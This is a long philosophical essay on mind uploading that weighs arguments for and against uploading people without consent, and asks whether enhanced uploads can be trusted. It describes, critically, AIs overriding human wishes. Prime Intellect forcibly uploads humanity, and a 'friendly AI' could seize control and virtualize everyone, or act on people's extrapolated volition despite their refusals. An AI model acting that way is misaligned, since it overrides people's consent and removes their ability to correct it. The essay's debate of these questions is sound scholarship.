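# Uploading whole populations: consent, and whether uploaded minds can be trusted with a hard takeoff

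## What mind uploading is and the two questions it raises

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure for copying the workings of a person's brain into a computer, so that the computer runs the same mind. Engineers would record the structure of that brain in fine detail and build a software model that thinks, remembers and acts as the person does. The resulting mind is called an upload, and the technical method is called whole brain emulation. Nobody can yet do this with a human brain. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an overview from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience organisation, puts the goal a few decades away.

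Most writing on uploading is about whether it could work and whether the person would survive it. Two further questions concern power over other people: whether anyone may upload people without their consent, and whether uploaded people should be free to make themselves far more intelligent than everyone else. The answers to both depend on what kind of thing an upload is.

### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

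The standard technical account of mind uploading is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It divides the process into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan, and simulating the result.

To scan a brain, technicians would preserve the tissue, cut it into pieces small enough to image, and image each piece in enough detail to show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Experts at the workshop behind the report mostly agreed on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software would then correct distortions in the images, trace each cell from slice to slice, identify its type and connections, and estimate the numbers a working model needs, such as how strongly each synapse passes on a signal. The result would be a database of the brain's parts. To run the model, a computer would start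 from the recorded state and repeatedly apply rules for how each part changes in response to its neighbours. The model would also need a simulated or robotic body to supply the brain with input.

The more recent LessWrong post *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* gives a slightly different list of core capabilities, which includes recording brain activity alongside mapping the brain's wiring and modelling it. Recording is presumably included because preserved tissue shows the brain's structure, but its neurons no longer fire.

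Sandberg and Bostrom define "emulation" more strictly than "simulation". Suppose a system's state x changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the system produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, after translating between the two ways of representing the state. An emulation must therefore reproduce the internal process as well as the behaviour. Brain activity is probably chaotic, so even a very good emulation would drift away from the original over time, and Sandberg and Bostrom settle for a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. An upload would act as the person might well have acted, but it would not predict exactly what the person would do.

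Building an upload would take little insight into how minds work, as the economist Robin Hanson explained in "If Uploads Come First" (Extropy, 1994). Programmers can move a program to a new kind of computer without understanding the program, provided they understand the language it is in. Similarly, engineers who knew how small units of the brain respond to their neighbours could copy the whole brain without knowing why it is intelligent. The plan assumes that below some level of detail, perhaps the synapse, a simpler rule can capture whatever difference the finer chemistry makes. If that assumption turns out to be false, Sandberg and Bostrom concede, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

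They also set out levels of success. At one level, the model behaves recognisably like a particular individual and has most of that person's memories and skills. At higher levels, it is conscious and counts as a continuation of the original person. The report examines only the levels up to individual behaviour and leaves consciousness and identity to philosophers. An engineer could therefore announce complete technical success while the question that matters most to a patient remained unanswered.

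### Destructive, gradual and non-destructive uploading

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) gives the usual definitions of destructive and non-destructive uploading. Destructive uploading destroys the brain during the scan. For example, technicians might freeze the brain and record it layer by layer as they slice it away. Non-destructive uploading leaves the brain intact, so the biological person and their upload exist side by side.

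Gradual uploading replaces the brain piece by piece while the mind keeps running. In the best-known version, from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *After Life* (1989), a robot surgeon operates on a conscious patient. The surgeon measures the top layer of brain tissue, writes a program that models it, and gives the patient a button that switches between the tissue and its simulation. Once the patient has pressed the button a few times and felt no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the tissue. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty. This procedure also destroys the brain, but it offers an unbroken stream of thought, which some people find reassuring about survival.

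The method matters for consent because non-destructive uploading looks harder than destructive uploading. Sandberg and Bostrom thought magnetic resonance imaging was the only non-invasive technique that could work even in principle. But the diffusion of water in living tissue stops it from resolving anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres, some 1,500 times coarser than the 5 nanometres that the workshop asked for. Gradual replacement would need a machine that can scan a living brain and connect to it seamlessly at the same time, and they point out that anyone who could build one could more easily take a brain apart and scan the pieces. Their assessment is from 2008 and new imaging methods could overturn it, but on present reasoning the first uploads would destroy the original brains. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be the same person as the original, and if it would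 not, the procedure kills the original person.

### What follows from being software

An upload is a stored state of a person's mind plus rules for updating it. A biological mind is confined to one brain that runs at one speed, but whoever controls the computer can copy an upload, change its speed, and do most of the other things people do to software.

Copying an upload means reading out its state and writing it into a second machine. The two minds are identical at first and diverge as their experiences differ. In his article, Hanson argues that a copy of a trained lawyer could start work at once, without a childhood or law school, so the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories can make hardware for them. A stored copy also works as a backup. If an accident destroys the running upload, its owner or friends can restart it from the last save, and it loses only its memories since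 then.

An operator can pause an upload by keeping its state and no longer applying the rules. The upload would notice no gap, only that the world had moved on. Its speed depends on the hardware. Moravec imagines a control that lets an upload think a thousand times faster than before, at which setting it would experience more than eighty years in a calendar month. An operator can also delete an upload without violence, by stopping the program and erasing the files, including the backups.

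Editing an uploaded mind takes knowledge that the other operations do not. Moravec expects uploads to tinker with themselves almost at once, first to delay the onset of boredom and then to add memory. Hanson instead assumes that people will learn to copy brains well before they understand how brains are organised, and he treats the ability to modify minds substantially as the end of the era he describes. Cruder changes could come earlier. Hanson mentions the equivalent of psychoactive drugs, or even torture, tried repeatedly from an identical starting point until something works. He does not advocate this, but he expects that someone would do it if it were effective.

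What happens to an upload depends heavily on who controls the machine it runs on. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* sketches a fairly benign future in which uploads have full legal rights and long prepaid contracts with the companies that own their servers. Even there, an upload exists only while some owner runs it, and the owner may stop after the contract expires. If server owners can run whatever they like, the same technology allows forced labour and experiments on copies. Hanson worries about piracy, because one stolen copy could become millions of slaves and torture would leave no physical evidence.

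### Where the debate came from

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of mind uploading to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts. Arthur C. Clarke included stored minds in a 1956 novel. Moravec popularised a technical version of the idea in his book *Mind Children* (1988), from which he adapted "After Life". He did not want humans to sit by while intelligent machines had all the interesting adventures. In the years that followed, transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, argued about uploading on mailing lists. Hanson credits discussions on one of these, the Extropians list, in his 1994 article, which shifted the focus from what uploading would be like for one person to how it would affect wages, populations and politics. Since 2009 people have also debated uploading on LessWrong,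 a web forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, where the discussion now gives more attention to AI. For example, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines whether emulations could make the arrival of superintelligence less dangerous.

### The question of consent

Could anyone ever be justified in uploading people without their consent, even the whole population of a society or the Earth?

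The claims that uploading is possible and that it is good for people who want it are easily mistaken for answers to whether anybody should do it. The first is a claim about brains and computers, and on the most demanding reading also about consciousness. The second is about the interests of the people who want it. Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, combines possibility and benefit when he calls his proposals real and highly desirable possibilities, though he speaks only for himself. A person can accept that the technology works and still doubt the benefit, perhaps because they think the upload would be someone else, or that life on another party's server is too precarious.

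Even if uploading would benefit people, it does not follow that others may upload those who do not want it. A surgeon must ask for the patient's consent even when an operation is safe and effective. Defending uploading without consent requires a further argument, such as that being left out would cause very great harm, that the refusal rests on a mistake, or that other people's needs outweigh the refusal. Someone can consistently oppose uploading without consent while accepting every hopeful claim about the technology.

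"Without consent" also covers people who have refused, people who cannot answer, such as infants or patients in a coma, and the many who have never been asked. An argument that justifies uploading a comatose patient may not justify uploading someone who said no. If one person is wrongly uploaded, relatives and courts outside can object. Uploading a whole population leaves few or no biological humans to notice if the procedure failed, and if it was destructive, it cannot be reversed.

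### The question of trust

Should uploaded people be trusted to begin raising their own intelligence, when that might lead quickly to superhuman power?

"Trusting an upload" can mean much less than this. It can mean letting an upload run, have friends, own property and be protected by the law, as societies do for almost any stranger. It can also mean letting an upload work, which requires some confidence in its honesty and competence but leaves employers and courts able to correct mistakes. Copying makes flaws in a worker more serious. In Hanson's example, a large share of all contract lawyers end up as copies of one upload, so they would all share any flaw in its character.

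Letting an upload enhance itself requires more trust. Intelligence enhancement means changing the upload so that it thinks better, rather than running it faster or copying it. The people who decide whether to allow this have evidence about the character of the person who was scanned, but the enhanced mind will hold the power, and its aims may have changed. They may also be unable to correct a mistake. In a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability within days or months, nobody else would have time to respond.

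Hanson's reply to fears of an upload revolt shows why these kinds of trust need separate treatment. In Extropy, he argues that short people don't kill all the tall people because they have tall friends, and because blond people might be next, after which nobody would be safe. He concludes that the best way to keep the peace is to integrate uploads fully into society. This is a good answer for uploads who live and work among rough equals, but it is much weaker for a mind so far ahead of everyone else that it has no reason to fear being attacked next.

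### How the questions meet

Whoever gains power first could decide for everyone else whether uploading requires consent. The *Digital People FAQ* predicts that digital people would become the dominant political and military players through numbers and speed alone, and would probably determine how biological humans live. Enhancement could concentrate that power much further, in a few uploads or in one. If the result were a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, that power would decide whether people could be uploaded against their will.

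It is hard to answer the question of trust without also addressing consent. An enhanced upload might upload everyone by force out of compassion, if it sincerely believed that uploading had saved its own life and felt sorry for the people still in bodies. Mass uploading also affects the question of trust, because a government or company that uploaded a population would control the machines everyone ran on. It could pause, copy or edit any of the uploaded minds and choose which ones to enhance.

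## The case for uploading people without their consent

The arguments for uploading people without their consent are that it would rescue them, increase total wellbeing, improve security, and give people what they would choose if they understood it better. They differ widely in whom they support uploading. The rescue argument applies to the dying, for example, while the security argument applies to everybody.

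### Rescue

Surgeons operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, and they do not wait for permission. They rely on presumed consent, which means acting on the assumption that a person who cannot be asked would agree. The rescue argument extends this practice to uploading:

1. When someone is about to die and nobody can ask what they want, others may use whatever gives them the best chance of survival.
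2. For some dying people, uploading gives the best chance.
3. So others may upload those people without asking.

Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) has a similar case. Two neutron stars collide, and a flash of gamma rays is about to hit the Earth. Yatima and Inoshiro, who live as software, travel to Atlanta to warn the "fleshers", people with biological bodies, who respond with suspicion and disbelief. The flash ravages the planet, and a flesher called Orlando is mortally wounded in the storm that follows. Yatima then uses the Introdus on him. According to Reboil's wiki page *Diaspora (novel)*, this device destructively scans a living body to create a digital emulation. If Orlando can no longer answer, Yatima is in much the same position as the surgeon.

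The fleshers who disbelieved the warning are different because they are healthy and able to speak before the flash. Surgeons don't presume consent from a patient who has just said no, so a rescuer who scanned these fleshers anyway could not cite surgical practice as a justification.

In *Killed by bad philosophy*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2010) argues that preserving the brain and later uploading it would cure death. He opens with a patient whose aneurysm is too deep in the brain for ordinary surgery, and a doctor who suggests an untested procedure. But the patient is awake, and the doctor explains the options to him and his wife. To make this a case for uploading without consent, we have to change the story so that the patient arrives unconscious.

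A much larger rescue takes place in Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. Prime Intellect, a computer that obeys Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, gains almost unlimited power over matter and space. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm through inaction. According to a reader's review on LibraryThing, the machine computes that it can prevent human death only by uploading everything into one enormous cyberspace and making everyone immortal. It does this to all of humanity without asking.

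Orlando is dying, but most of the people Prime Intellect converts face certain death only in the sense that every mortal does. The rescue argument no longer justifies acting without consent when "certain death" covers people like these, because there are decades in which to ask a healthy thirty-year-old.

### Calculating the chance of survival

Whether destructive uploading counts as a rescue depends on three probabilities: the chance b that the person survives in their body if left alone, the chance s that the scan produces a working upload, and the chance i that a working upload is the same person. Philosophers disagree widely about i. Because destructive uploading destroys the body, the person's chance of surviving it is s × i, so it improves their prospects only if s × i is greater than b.

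Suppose that b is 0.1, s is 0.8 and i is 0.3. Uploading then gives the person a 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 chance of survival, against 0.1 if they are left alone. If survival is all that matters, the rescuer should go ahead, even while thinking that the upload would probably be somebody else. The two options would be equal if i fell to 0.125.

For a healthy person, with b at 0.99, the same procedure would lower the chance of survival to 0.8, even if the rescuer were certain that the upload would be the same person. If the scanner never failed, the rescuer would still need to be more than 99 percent confident of that for uploading to improve the person's chances.

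By this calculation, it is therefore better to wait. With these figures for s and i, uploading helps only once a person's chance of surviving in their body falls below 0.24, and until then there is usually time to ask for consent. An illness that attacks the brain is an exception, because a late scan would record a damaged mind. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2017) avoids this complication by imagining 21-year-olds whose disease has severely damaged their bodies but left their brains intact, with just enough time to scan them before they die.

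The sum also treats every outcome as either survival or death, but some people value outcomes in between. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Merging with AI would be suicide for the human mind* does not want to die, but calls being dead while an AI simulates their memories and personality the "second-best" outcome. Somebody with that preference gets more from uploading than 0.24 suggests, while somebody who fears that a server's owner would mistreat the upload gets less, and could reasonably think a bad life on a server worse than death. The sum also leaves out the length and quality of the two lives, and the person's refusal, if they gave one.

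The two probabilities also differ in kind. Engineers could estimate s by scanning many brains and counting the failures. They could not estimate i this way, because an upload would have the same memories and make the same claims about who it was whether it was the original person or a new one. The 0.3 is a degree of confidence in a philosophical view, and if that view is right about one upload, it is presumably right about everyone scanned the same way.

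This makes little difference to one patient but a large difference to a whole population. Imagine that a flash like the one in *Diaspora* threatens a billion people and that the same figures apply. If rescuers do nothing, about 100 million people survive in their bodies. If they upload everyone, about 800 million scans work. There is then a 30 percent chance that all 800 million have survived, so the expected number of survivors is 240 million, which is better than 100 million. But there is also a 70 percent chance that no one has survived.

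Some people would refuse that gamble. Kent notes that many people think the extinction of humanity would be far worse than the death of 99 percent of it. Uploading everyone would cause extinction unless the uploads were conscious, in which case a society of new people with the old memories would carry on. Rescuers who were unsure whether uploads would be conscious could limit the damage by uploading only some people, most obviously those who wanted it, and sheltering the rest.

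### Welfare

The rescue argument cannot justify uploading healthy people. An argument from welfare might:

1. The right policy is the one that produces the most wellbeing in total, whoever enjoys it.
2. Uploads could live longer and better than biological people, on fewer resources.
3. The distress of those whom the policy forces would be smaller than the gain.
4. So people may be uploaded against their will.

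Total utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing in total. They treat a refusal to be uploaded as evidence that uploading will cause distress, which larger benefits can outweigh.

Counting expected years of life, rather than only the chance of survival, can reverse the comparison. Suppose a healthy person has a 0.99 chance of surviving without uploading and would then have 40 good years left, which makes 39.6 expected years. If uploading gives a 0.24 chance of survival followed by 500 equally good years, it gives 120 expected years. With these odds, uploading gives more expected years if the uploaded life would last longer than about 165 years. A planner could therefore think that uploading would probably kill a healthy person and still recommend it, even for that person's own sake.

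Once minds can be copied, the argument for uploading unwilling people becomes an argument for replacing them. Kent asks whether it is better to emulate N different people once each or to emulate one person, Alice, N times. If each life has value V and values add up, both options are worth N × V. Copying Alice would almost certainly be cheaper, because it takes one scan instead of N. A planner who wanted the greatest total could therefore scan a single willing Alice and run as many copies as the hardware allowed. The planner would have no particular reason to upload anyone who refused, but might well want their land and energy to run more copies.

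To avoid this, a defender could say that different lives are worth more than copies of one life, an intuition Kent finds hard to escape. "Replication inferiority" is his term for the view that N runs of Alice's life are worth less than N different lives, and "replication futility" is the stronger view that they are worth no more than one. He also argues that tiny variations cannot make much difference. If Alice's second life differs from her first only in the shade of one pixel in her visual field for a moment, it adds hardly any more value than an exact copy.

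On either view, unwilling people become worth scanning because their minds are unlike the ones already running. A planner would then need to measure how different two lives are. Kent sketches a distance d(L, L′) between two lives that limits how much value a set of similar lives can have. But this measure might imply that some groups of people alive today are too alike to be worth as much as the same number chosen at random. Kent hopes that a sensible measure would rule this out, though he can't show that it must. And with billions of volunteers already uploaded, it is unclear how much variety one more unwilling person would add.

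The promise of a longer and better life is also open to doubt. LibraryThing's reviewer describes the "death jockeys" of Williams's novel, immortals who seek out as much suffering and come as close to death as Prime Intellect will allow. In notes on the novel, Williams recalls sitting in casinos with card counters so skilled that the game bored them, even when they won or lost tens of thousands of dollars in an hour. He thinks people enjoy accomplishing things more than having power, and that any stable form of immortality would need a way to undo growth, such as gradual forgetting. A novel and an anecdote about gamblers are weak evidence about uploads, who might be able to change what bores them. Still, a planner who multiplies years of life by a constant level of happiness is assuming that uploads would not grow bored.

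The deepest disagreement is over whether to add up wellbeing at all. Kent observes that relatively few people are strict utilitarians, and he cites Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from resources that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone else's interests to it. Uploads that turned electricity into happiness very efficiently would come close to being utility monsters. Readers who reject that sacrifice will not accept that the welfare of uploads is enough to override a person's refusal to be uploaded.

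### Security

The argument from security starts with the harm that people in bodies could do:

1. As technology improves, a few people could gain the means to destroy everyone else, or to take over the AI that protects them.
2. An AI that ran everyone as software could prevent this.
3. Turning a person into software does them no harm.
4. So a powerful AI with good aims may upload everyone, willing or not.

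In an online discussion about how to secure a friendly AI (a superhuman AI built to have aims that are good for people), one participant suggested that such an AI could make itself physically safe by taking over the world and "virtualizing" everyone else. It could also find and repair low-level weaknesses, such as bugs in its processors. Higher-level weaknesses would remain because they are hard to tell apart from flaws in the AI's aims, so the participant wanted the builders to raise their own intelligence by safer means before attempting a friendly AI.

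The security argument allows no exemptions. Someone who uploads people to save their lives can exempt anyone who is not dying, and a utilitarian can exempt anyone whose distress would outweigh the benefit. But a security planner has the most reason to upload those who refuse, because even a few people left with bodies and tools could attack the machines everyone else depends on.

Another participant objected that copying people's minds and removing the originals would be killing them. The first participant replied that the scenario assumed uploading was harmless. If the AI concluded otherwise, it could keep people's bodies alive and place them in virtual environments, as in the film *The Matrix*. With that alternative, the proposal no longer depends on whether people survive uploading. But the reply also shows that the security comes from controlling what people can reach, which an AI could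 do without uploading anyone. Guarding the few most dangerous technologies might provide much of the same protection while leaving people where they are, and anyone who makes the security argument should explain why that would fail.

Critics in the discussion also doubted that software would be safer. One claimed that physical walls are stronger than logical ones, so moving everyone into software might make security worse. A single flaw in a shared system could expose everyone at once, while people in separate bodies across a planet are hard to attack together. A sufficiently capable AI might remove most such flaws, but Williams argues that even an AI on the scale of Prime Intellect would make mistakes unless its understanding and control were perfect, and that the more powerful it was, the more damage a mistake could do. In the last part of his novel, the characters believe that the Change,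 the book's name for the conversion, has been undone. Lawrence, who built Prime Intellect, tells a woman named Caroline that undoing it also erased about ten thousand years of civilization.

### Extrapolated volition

Some defenders of friendly AI answer worries like these by saying that people should trust its judgement over their own. If its method for answering moral questions is more reliable than any human's, then its decision to upload everyone would be good evidence that uploading everyone was right. The same thought can be put in terms of what people themselves want. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and the argument from it runs:

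1. When what a person says they want conflicts with their extrapolated volition, others should follow the extrapolated volition.
2. People refuse uploading because they are mistaken or have not thought it through.
3. If they understood, they would agree.
4. So uploading them gives them what they really want.

The argument is most persuasive in the case of the fleshers in *Diaspora*, some of whom reject a true warning. If a flesher wants above all to live, and refuses to be scanned only because she thinks Yatima is lying about the flash, her refusal defeats her own purpose. Yatima could correct the mistake if there were time. For much the same reason, a bystander might pull a stranger off a bridge that is about to collapse.

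Other refusals do not rest on a mistake of this kind. *Uploads are impossible*, a LessWrong post by someone who has thought about uploading at length, rejects the idea. Some of its objections are factual, for example that much of a person's personality is stored in the body outside the brain, and that nobody could verify that an upload had worked. Better science could settle some of these, but the author also wants human beings as we know them to go on living. That preference could remain even after an AI had corrected every factual error in the post. To predict that the author would then agree to be uploaded, the AI would have to predict a change in the author's values, and it would no longer be obvious whose wishes the AI was following.

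A belief that uploading is death falls between the two. If it is false, correcting it is like telling the flesher about the flash. But if there is no fact for the AI to discover, and the belief partly expresses what a person cares about in their own survival, then "correcting" it means persuading them to care about something else.

Defenders of the argument also have to explain why the AI does not simply talk to people. An AI clever enough to predict that people would agree once they understood should usually be able to explain uploading to them and get their actual consent. Extrapolation is needed only where explanation is too slow, as with the flash, or where people would not listen. The AI would also have to extrapolate each person's answer separately, because a prediction that most people would agree gives it no authority to upload those who would not.

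Williams considers how a machine might come to override people's stated wishes in this way. He thinks Prime Intellect's aims were badly designed because they were defined in terms of immediate human desires. He suggests reading the novel's ending as the machine discovering that it cannot rely entirely on what people think they need. On this reading, Caroline would still be furious when she learned the truth, and Williams mentions controlled forgetting as one remedy. But a machine that can make people forget their objections can also produce their approval, so their later gratitude would be poor evidence that it had predicted their wishes correctly.

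### Who defends uploading people by force

Outright defenders of forced uploading are hard to find. Egan and Williams explore it in fiction, and Williams calls his machine's ethical design inadequate for something with godlike power. Kent asks how to value copied lives, and he sets aside doubts about consciousness and identity to keep his thought experiment simple. The participant who proposed virtualizing everyone was not sure it was harmless, and preferred that the AI not do it if it wasn't. Someone else proposed an AI that would make all conscious experience match a virtual utopia designed in advance, partly to avoid having to work out what every person wants. They offered this mostly as a lower bound that would at least be better than everyone dying.

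*Uploads are impossible* suggests that the view may be more common than this. It accuses people on both sides of the AI safety debate of wanting to force digital life on others, and reports that leaders of the community say "biology is over" without explaining what would happen to the majority who disagree. One commenter calls universal uploading of the unwilling a "pretty crazy" position and says that none of the people cited in the post endorse it. The same commenter distinguishes predicting the end of biology from hoping for it, and is confident that those leaders would be unhappy with a future in which people could not choose to live out their lives as biological humans. Even an enthusiast in the thread, who expects to replace the fine structure of their own body within five decades, thinks that people who like the human form should get to keep it.

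Prominent writers who expect most of humanity to leave biology behind generally describe a voluntary process. In Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, companies eventually scan most of the humans who are willing. Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999, according to the magazine The New Atlantis, that people would merge with technology voluntarily, so almost none of our kind would be left by 2100. Even without force, a person who wanted to stay biological might find it difficult. The commenter who called forced uploading crazy also thinks biological people may be unable to find work, because a robot could do anything they can, but better and for a cent an hour. The commenter hopes that a universal basic income would support them.

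## The case for requiring consent

People who would require consent think the benefits of uploading should be offered to others, who may refuse them. Some of their reasons apply no matter who hosts the uploads, while others depend on whether the host can be trusted.

### Authority over body and mind

Competent adults decide what others may do to their bodies. In a New York case in 1914, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a surgeon who operates on an adult of sound mind without consent commits an assault. In general, the surgeon is liable even if the operation helped. Governments sometimes override this authority, for example through quarantine or compulsory vaccination, but those measures mainly protect other people. They also leave everyone with the body and mind they had before, whereas a destructive scan takes the whole brain apart.

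A forced non-destructive scan would be a serious wrong even though it would leave the body unharmed. Someone scanned in their sleep might never find out. The file would hold the person's memories and secrets, and whoever had it could run the copy and question it.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that developers can't justify mistreating an emulation by also giving it a great deal of pleasure. They borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. If I steal $1,000 from a colleague, I can't justify the theft by pointing out that I once helped her get a large pay rise. They add that benefiting one person doesn't compensate another, so a generous gift to a stranger wouldn't make up for the theft either. If they are right, the happiness of a billion willing uploads would not excuse uploading one person against their will.

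Surgery is a closer comparison than the pay rise and the theft, which are separate events, because the benefit of uploading comes from the scan itself. Bradley and Saad accept that causing suffering may not be wrong when it is needed to prevent greater harm, as in many medical treatments. But a surgeon who cuts into a competent patient normally needs the patient's agreement as well as a good prognosis.

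### A scan that nobody can undo

Nobody could reassemble a brain after a destructive scan, so someone who wakes as an upload and wants their body back cannot have it. A patient who receives an unwanted blood transfusion, by contrast, can complain, sue the hospital and refuse the next one.

Backups make mistakes after uploading less serious, but they don't help with the scan. A biological brain has no backup, so if a destructive scan fails, the person dies.

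The first people scanned would run the greatest risk. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) examines how the ethics of emulation should affect policy, starting with animals, which researchers would probably emulate first. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recommends assuming that an emulated animal can suffer as the real one does, and suggests giving it virtual painkillers. The article compares destructively scanning a human to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of success. Sandberg warns that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of". Researchers might have no right to switch them off, and it is unclear whether they could store them while trying to make a better version. In a talk covered by io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he added that an emulation might have rights but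 be unable to express its wishes.

The comparison with assisted suicide depends on consent, because a person who dies by assisted suicide has asked to die. Without that request, a scan with unknown odds is closer to homicide, or at best to medical research on an unwilling subject. Under research ethics, investigators may not enrol a competent adult without informed consent, even when the risks are negligible, and a volunteer can normally withdraw at any time. A damaged upload that could not communicate would have no way to withdraw.

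Consent would not make every experiment acceptable, either. Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for a lethal experiment if a backup will replace it, but notes that current views on self-experimentation rule out such experiments.

### Disagreement about a good life

People disagree about how much a long life matters, whether ageing is part of a good one, and what their religion permits. They also disagree about whether an upload would be the same person. The rescuer who estimated that a dying patient had a 0.24 chance of surviving through uploading, against 0.1 in her body, was 30 percent confident that the upload would be her. If the patient is only 5 percent confident, her chance by her own estimate is 0.04, and she should refuse. She hasn't made an error that an engineer could correct. Requiring consent makes the decision follow her estimate, and she is the one who will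 die if it is wrong.

Some reasons for refusing to be uploaded have nothing to do with survival. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing it was all really happening. He thought we would have good reason not to plug in, because we want to actually do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make. If he is right, someone who turns down a delightful life on a server may fully understand the offer and value something else more.

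Nozick's experience machine is a stronger objection to sealed virtual worlds, like those a security planner might use to keep people away from dangerous technology, than to other kinds of uploading. An upload outside a sealed world could have a robot body or a job, and could telephone its biological relatives. Even in a virtual room, two uploads who quarrel are having a real quarrel. Uploading a whole population could come close to creating a sealed world even if nobody planned to deceive anyone, because few or no people would be left outside to talk to, and one host might supply everything that everyone perceived.

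A common reply to Nozick is that people who refuse the experience machine are showing status quo bias, a preference for whatever they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had lived in the machine all along and could now leave for their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, about half chose to stay. If contact with reality mattered to everyone as much as Nozick thought, nearly all of them should have left.

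This weakens the experience machine as evidence that reality matters more than a pleasant life, but it does much less to justify forced uploading. People's attachment to their existing friends, work and surroundings is not obviously a mistake, and the same attachment would count against forcing contented uploads back into bodies. De Brigard's students also disagreed, so a planner who made the same choice for all of them would have chosen wrongly for about half.

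### What a host can do to an upload

Whoever controls the hardware an upload runs on can pause, copy, edit or delete the upload. Sandberg, in a paper quoted in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), adds that some violations, such as illicit copying, could be undetectable.

Chomanski starts from a definition of vulnerability by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish, can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats this as the extreme case. B is less vulnerable if there are several independent suppliers, if the thing matters less, or if rules limit A's freedom to refuse. A citizen can buy food from many shops, but if one organisation ran a whole uploaded population, every upload would need processor time from that organisation to exist, and there might be nobody outside to enforce limits on its power.

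Airline passengers trust a pilot with their lives. Chomanski argues that this extreme dependence is unobjectionable partly because they choose it, and because it lasts only a few hours. The dependence of small children is a closer comparison, but children grow out of it, while an upload might have an adult's mind and remain dependent for its whole existence. Chomanski is writing about creating new emulations, which nobody can consult beforehand. Forced uploading is harder to defend in this respect, because it overrides the refusal of a person who already exists.

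A host could do terrible things to an upload without intending to be cruel. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an emulation that a company called OpenMind builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She is not an upload of any one person, but OpenMind could treat an upload the same way. To make her safe and useful, its engineers erase her memories, trick her into thinking she has escaped, and induce fear or anxiety when she has unwelcome thoughts. For office work, they start her from a state in which she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. One stage of this treatment lasts about 10 million years for Emma and just under two years for the company. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in her treatment, including brainwashing, constant surveillance and having no say in the rules she lives under. Even if she said she was happy, that would prove little, because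 the engineers had shaped her attitudes.

Deliberate torture is also possible, and a long life gives it more time to happen. If each year there is a one in a thousand chance that somebody steals a copy of an upload and abuses it, the chance of this happening at least once in 500 years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. The yearly risk need not stay the same. Capture and enslavement were once real dangers for ordinary people in many places, and better institutions greatly reduced them. Uploads might build similar protections, although a stolen copy is much easier to hide than a kidnapped person.

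How much technical security could help is uncertain. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour open development of brain emulation. They argue that openness would make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Legal rights would also help. A writer for io9 proposes several for conscious emulations, including rights not to be shut down or edited against their will. An upload might also need a right to leave. Black, in *Novel beings and assisted nonexistence*, considers how the law might treat new kinds of beings that need help to end their own existence. An unwilling upload might be one of them, because it could not die if its host refused to delete it.

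Chomanski prefers competing institutions to a central one, because then no single host would have complete control. A central authority could inspect every computation and stop anyone from torturing a copy, but if it became the abuser, nobody could stop it.

These dangers would matter much less if the host always acted justly. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, on condition that a man called Balthasar controls a device that can alter the child's personality or kill the child. Chomanski thinks he may accept if Balthasar and everyone else can be relied on to act justly, but not if people are cruel and selfish. A defender of forced uploading could say that a friendly AI would be like the just Balthasar. That answers the worry about abuse, but the embryo had no other life to lose and had refused nothing. Even a perfectly trustworthy host would be overriding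 an unwilling adult's decision about her own body.

### Where emergency treatment stops

The rescue argument appeals to emergency medicine, but the emergency exception to consent is too narrow to support it. Cardozo made the exception for unconscious patients who need an operation before anyone can obtain their consent. It applies when a patient has not expressed a decision, so doctors cannot use it to override a competent refusal.

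A Canadian case shows how firmly courts can uphold the requirement for consent. In 1979, Georgette Malette arrived at an Ontario hospital unconscious and badly injured after a car crash. A nurse found a card in her purse saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood transfusions under any circumstances. The doctor, David Shulman, gave her blood anyway, and she recovered. She sued him for battery and won $20,000. The Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld the award in 1990, even though she was unconscious when he gave her the blood and it may well have saved her life, because she had already refused transfusions through the card.

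By the same reasoning, a rescuer may upload Orlando, the dying man in *Diaspora*, if nothing suggests he would object, but not a flesher who has understood the warning and still said no. Doctors should try to correct a patient's factual mistakes, but competent patients may refuse treatment for reasons their doctors think foolish.

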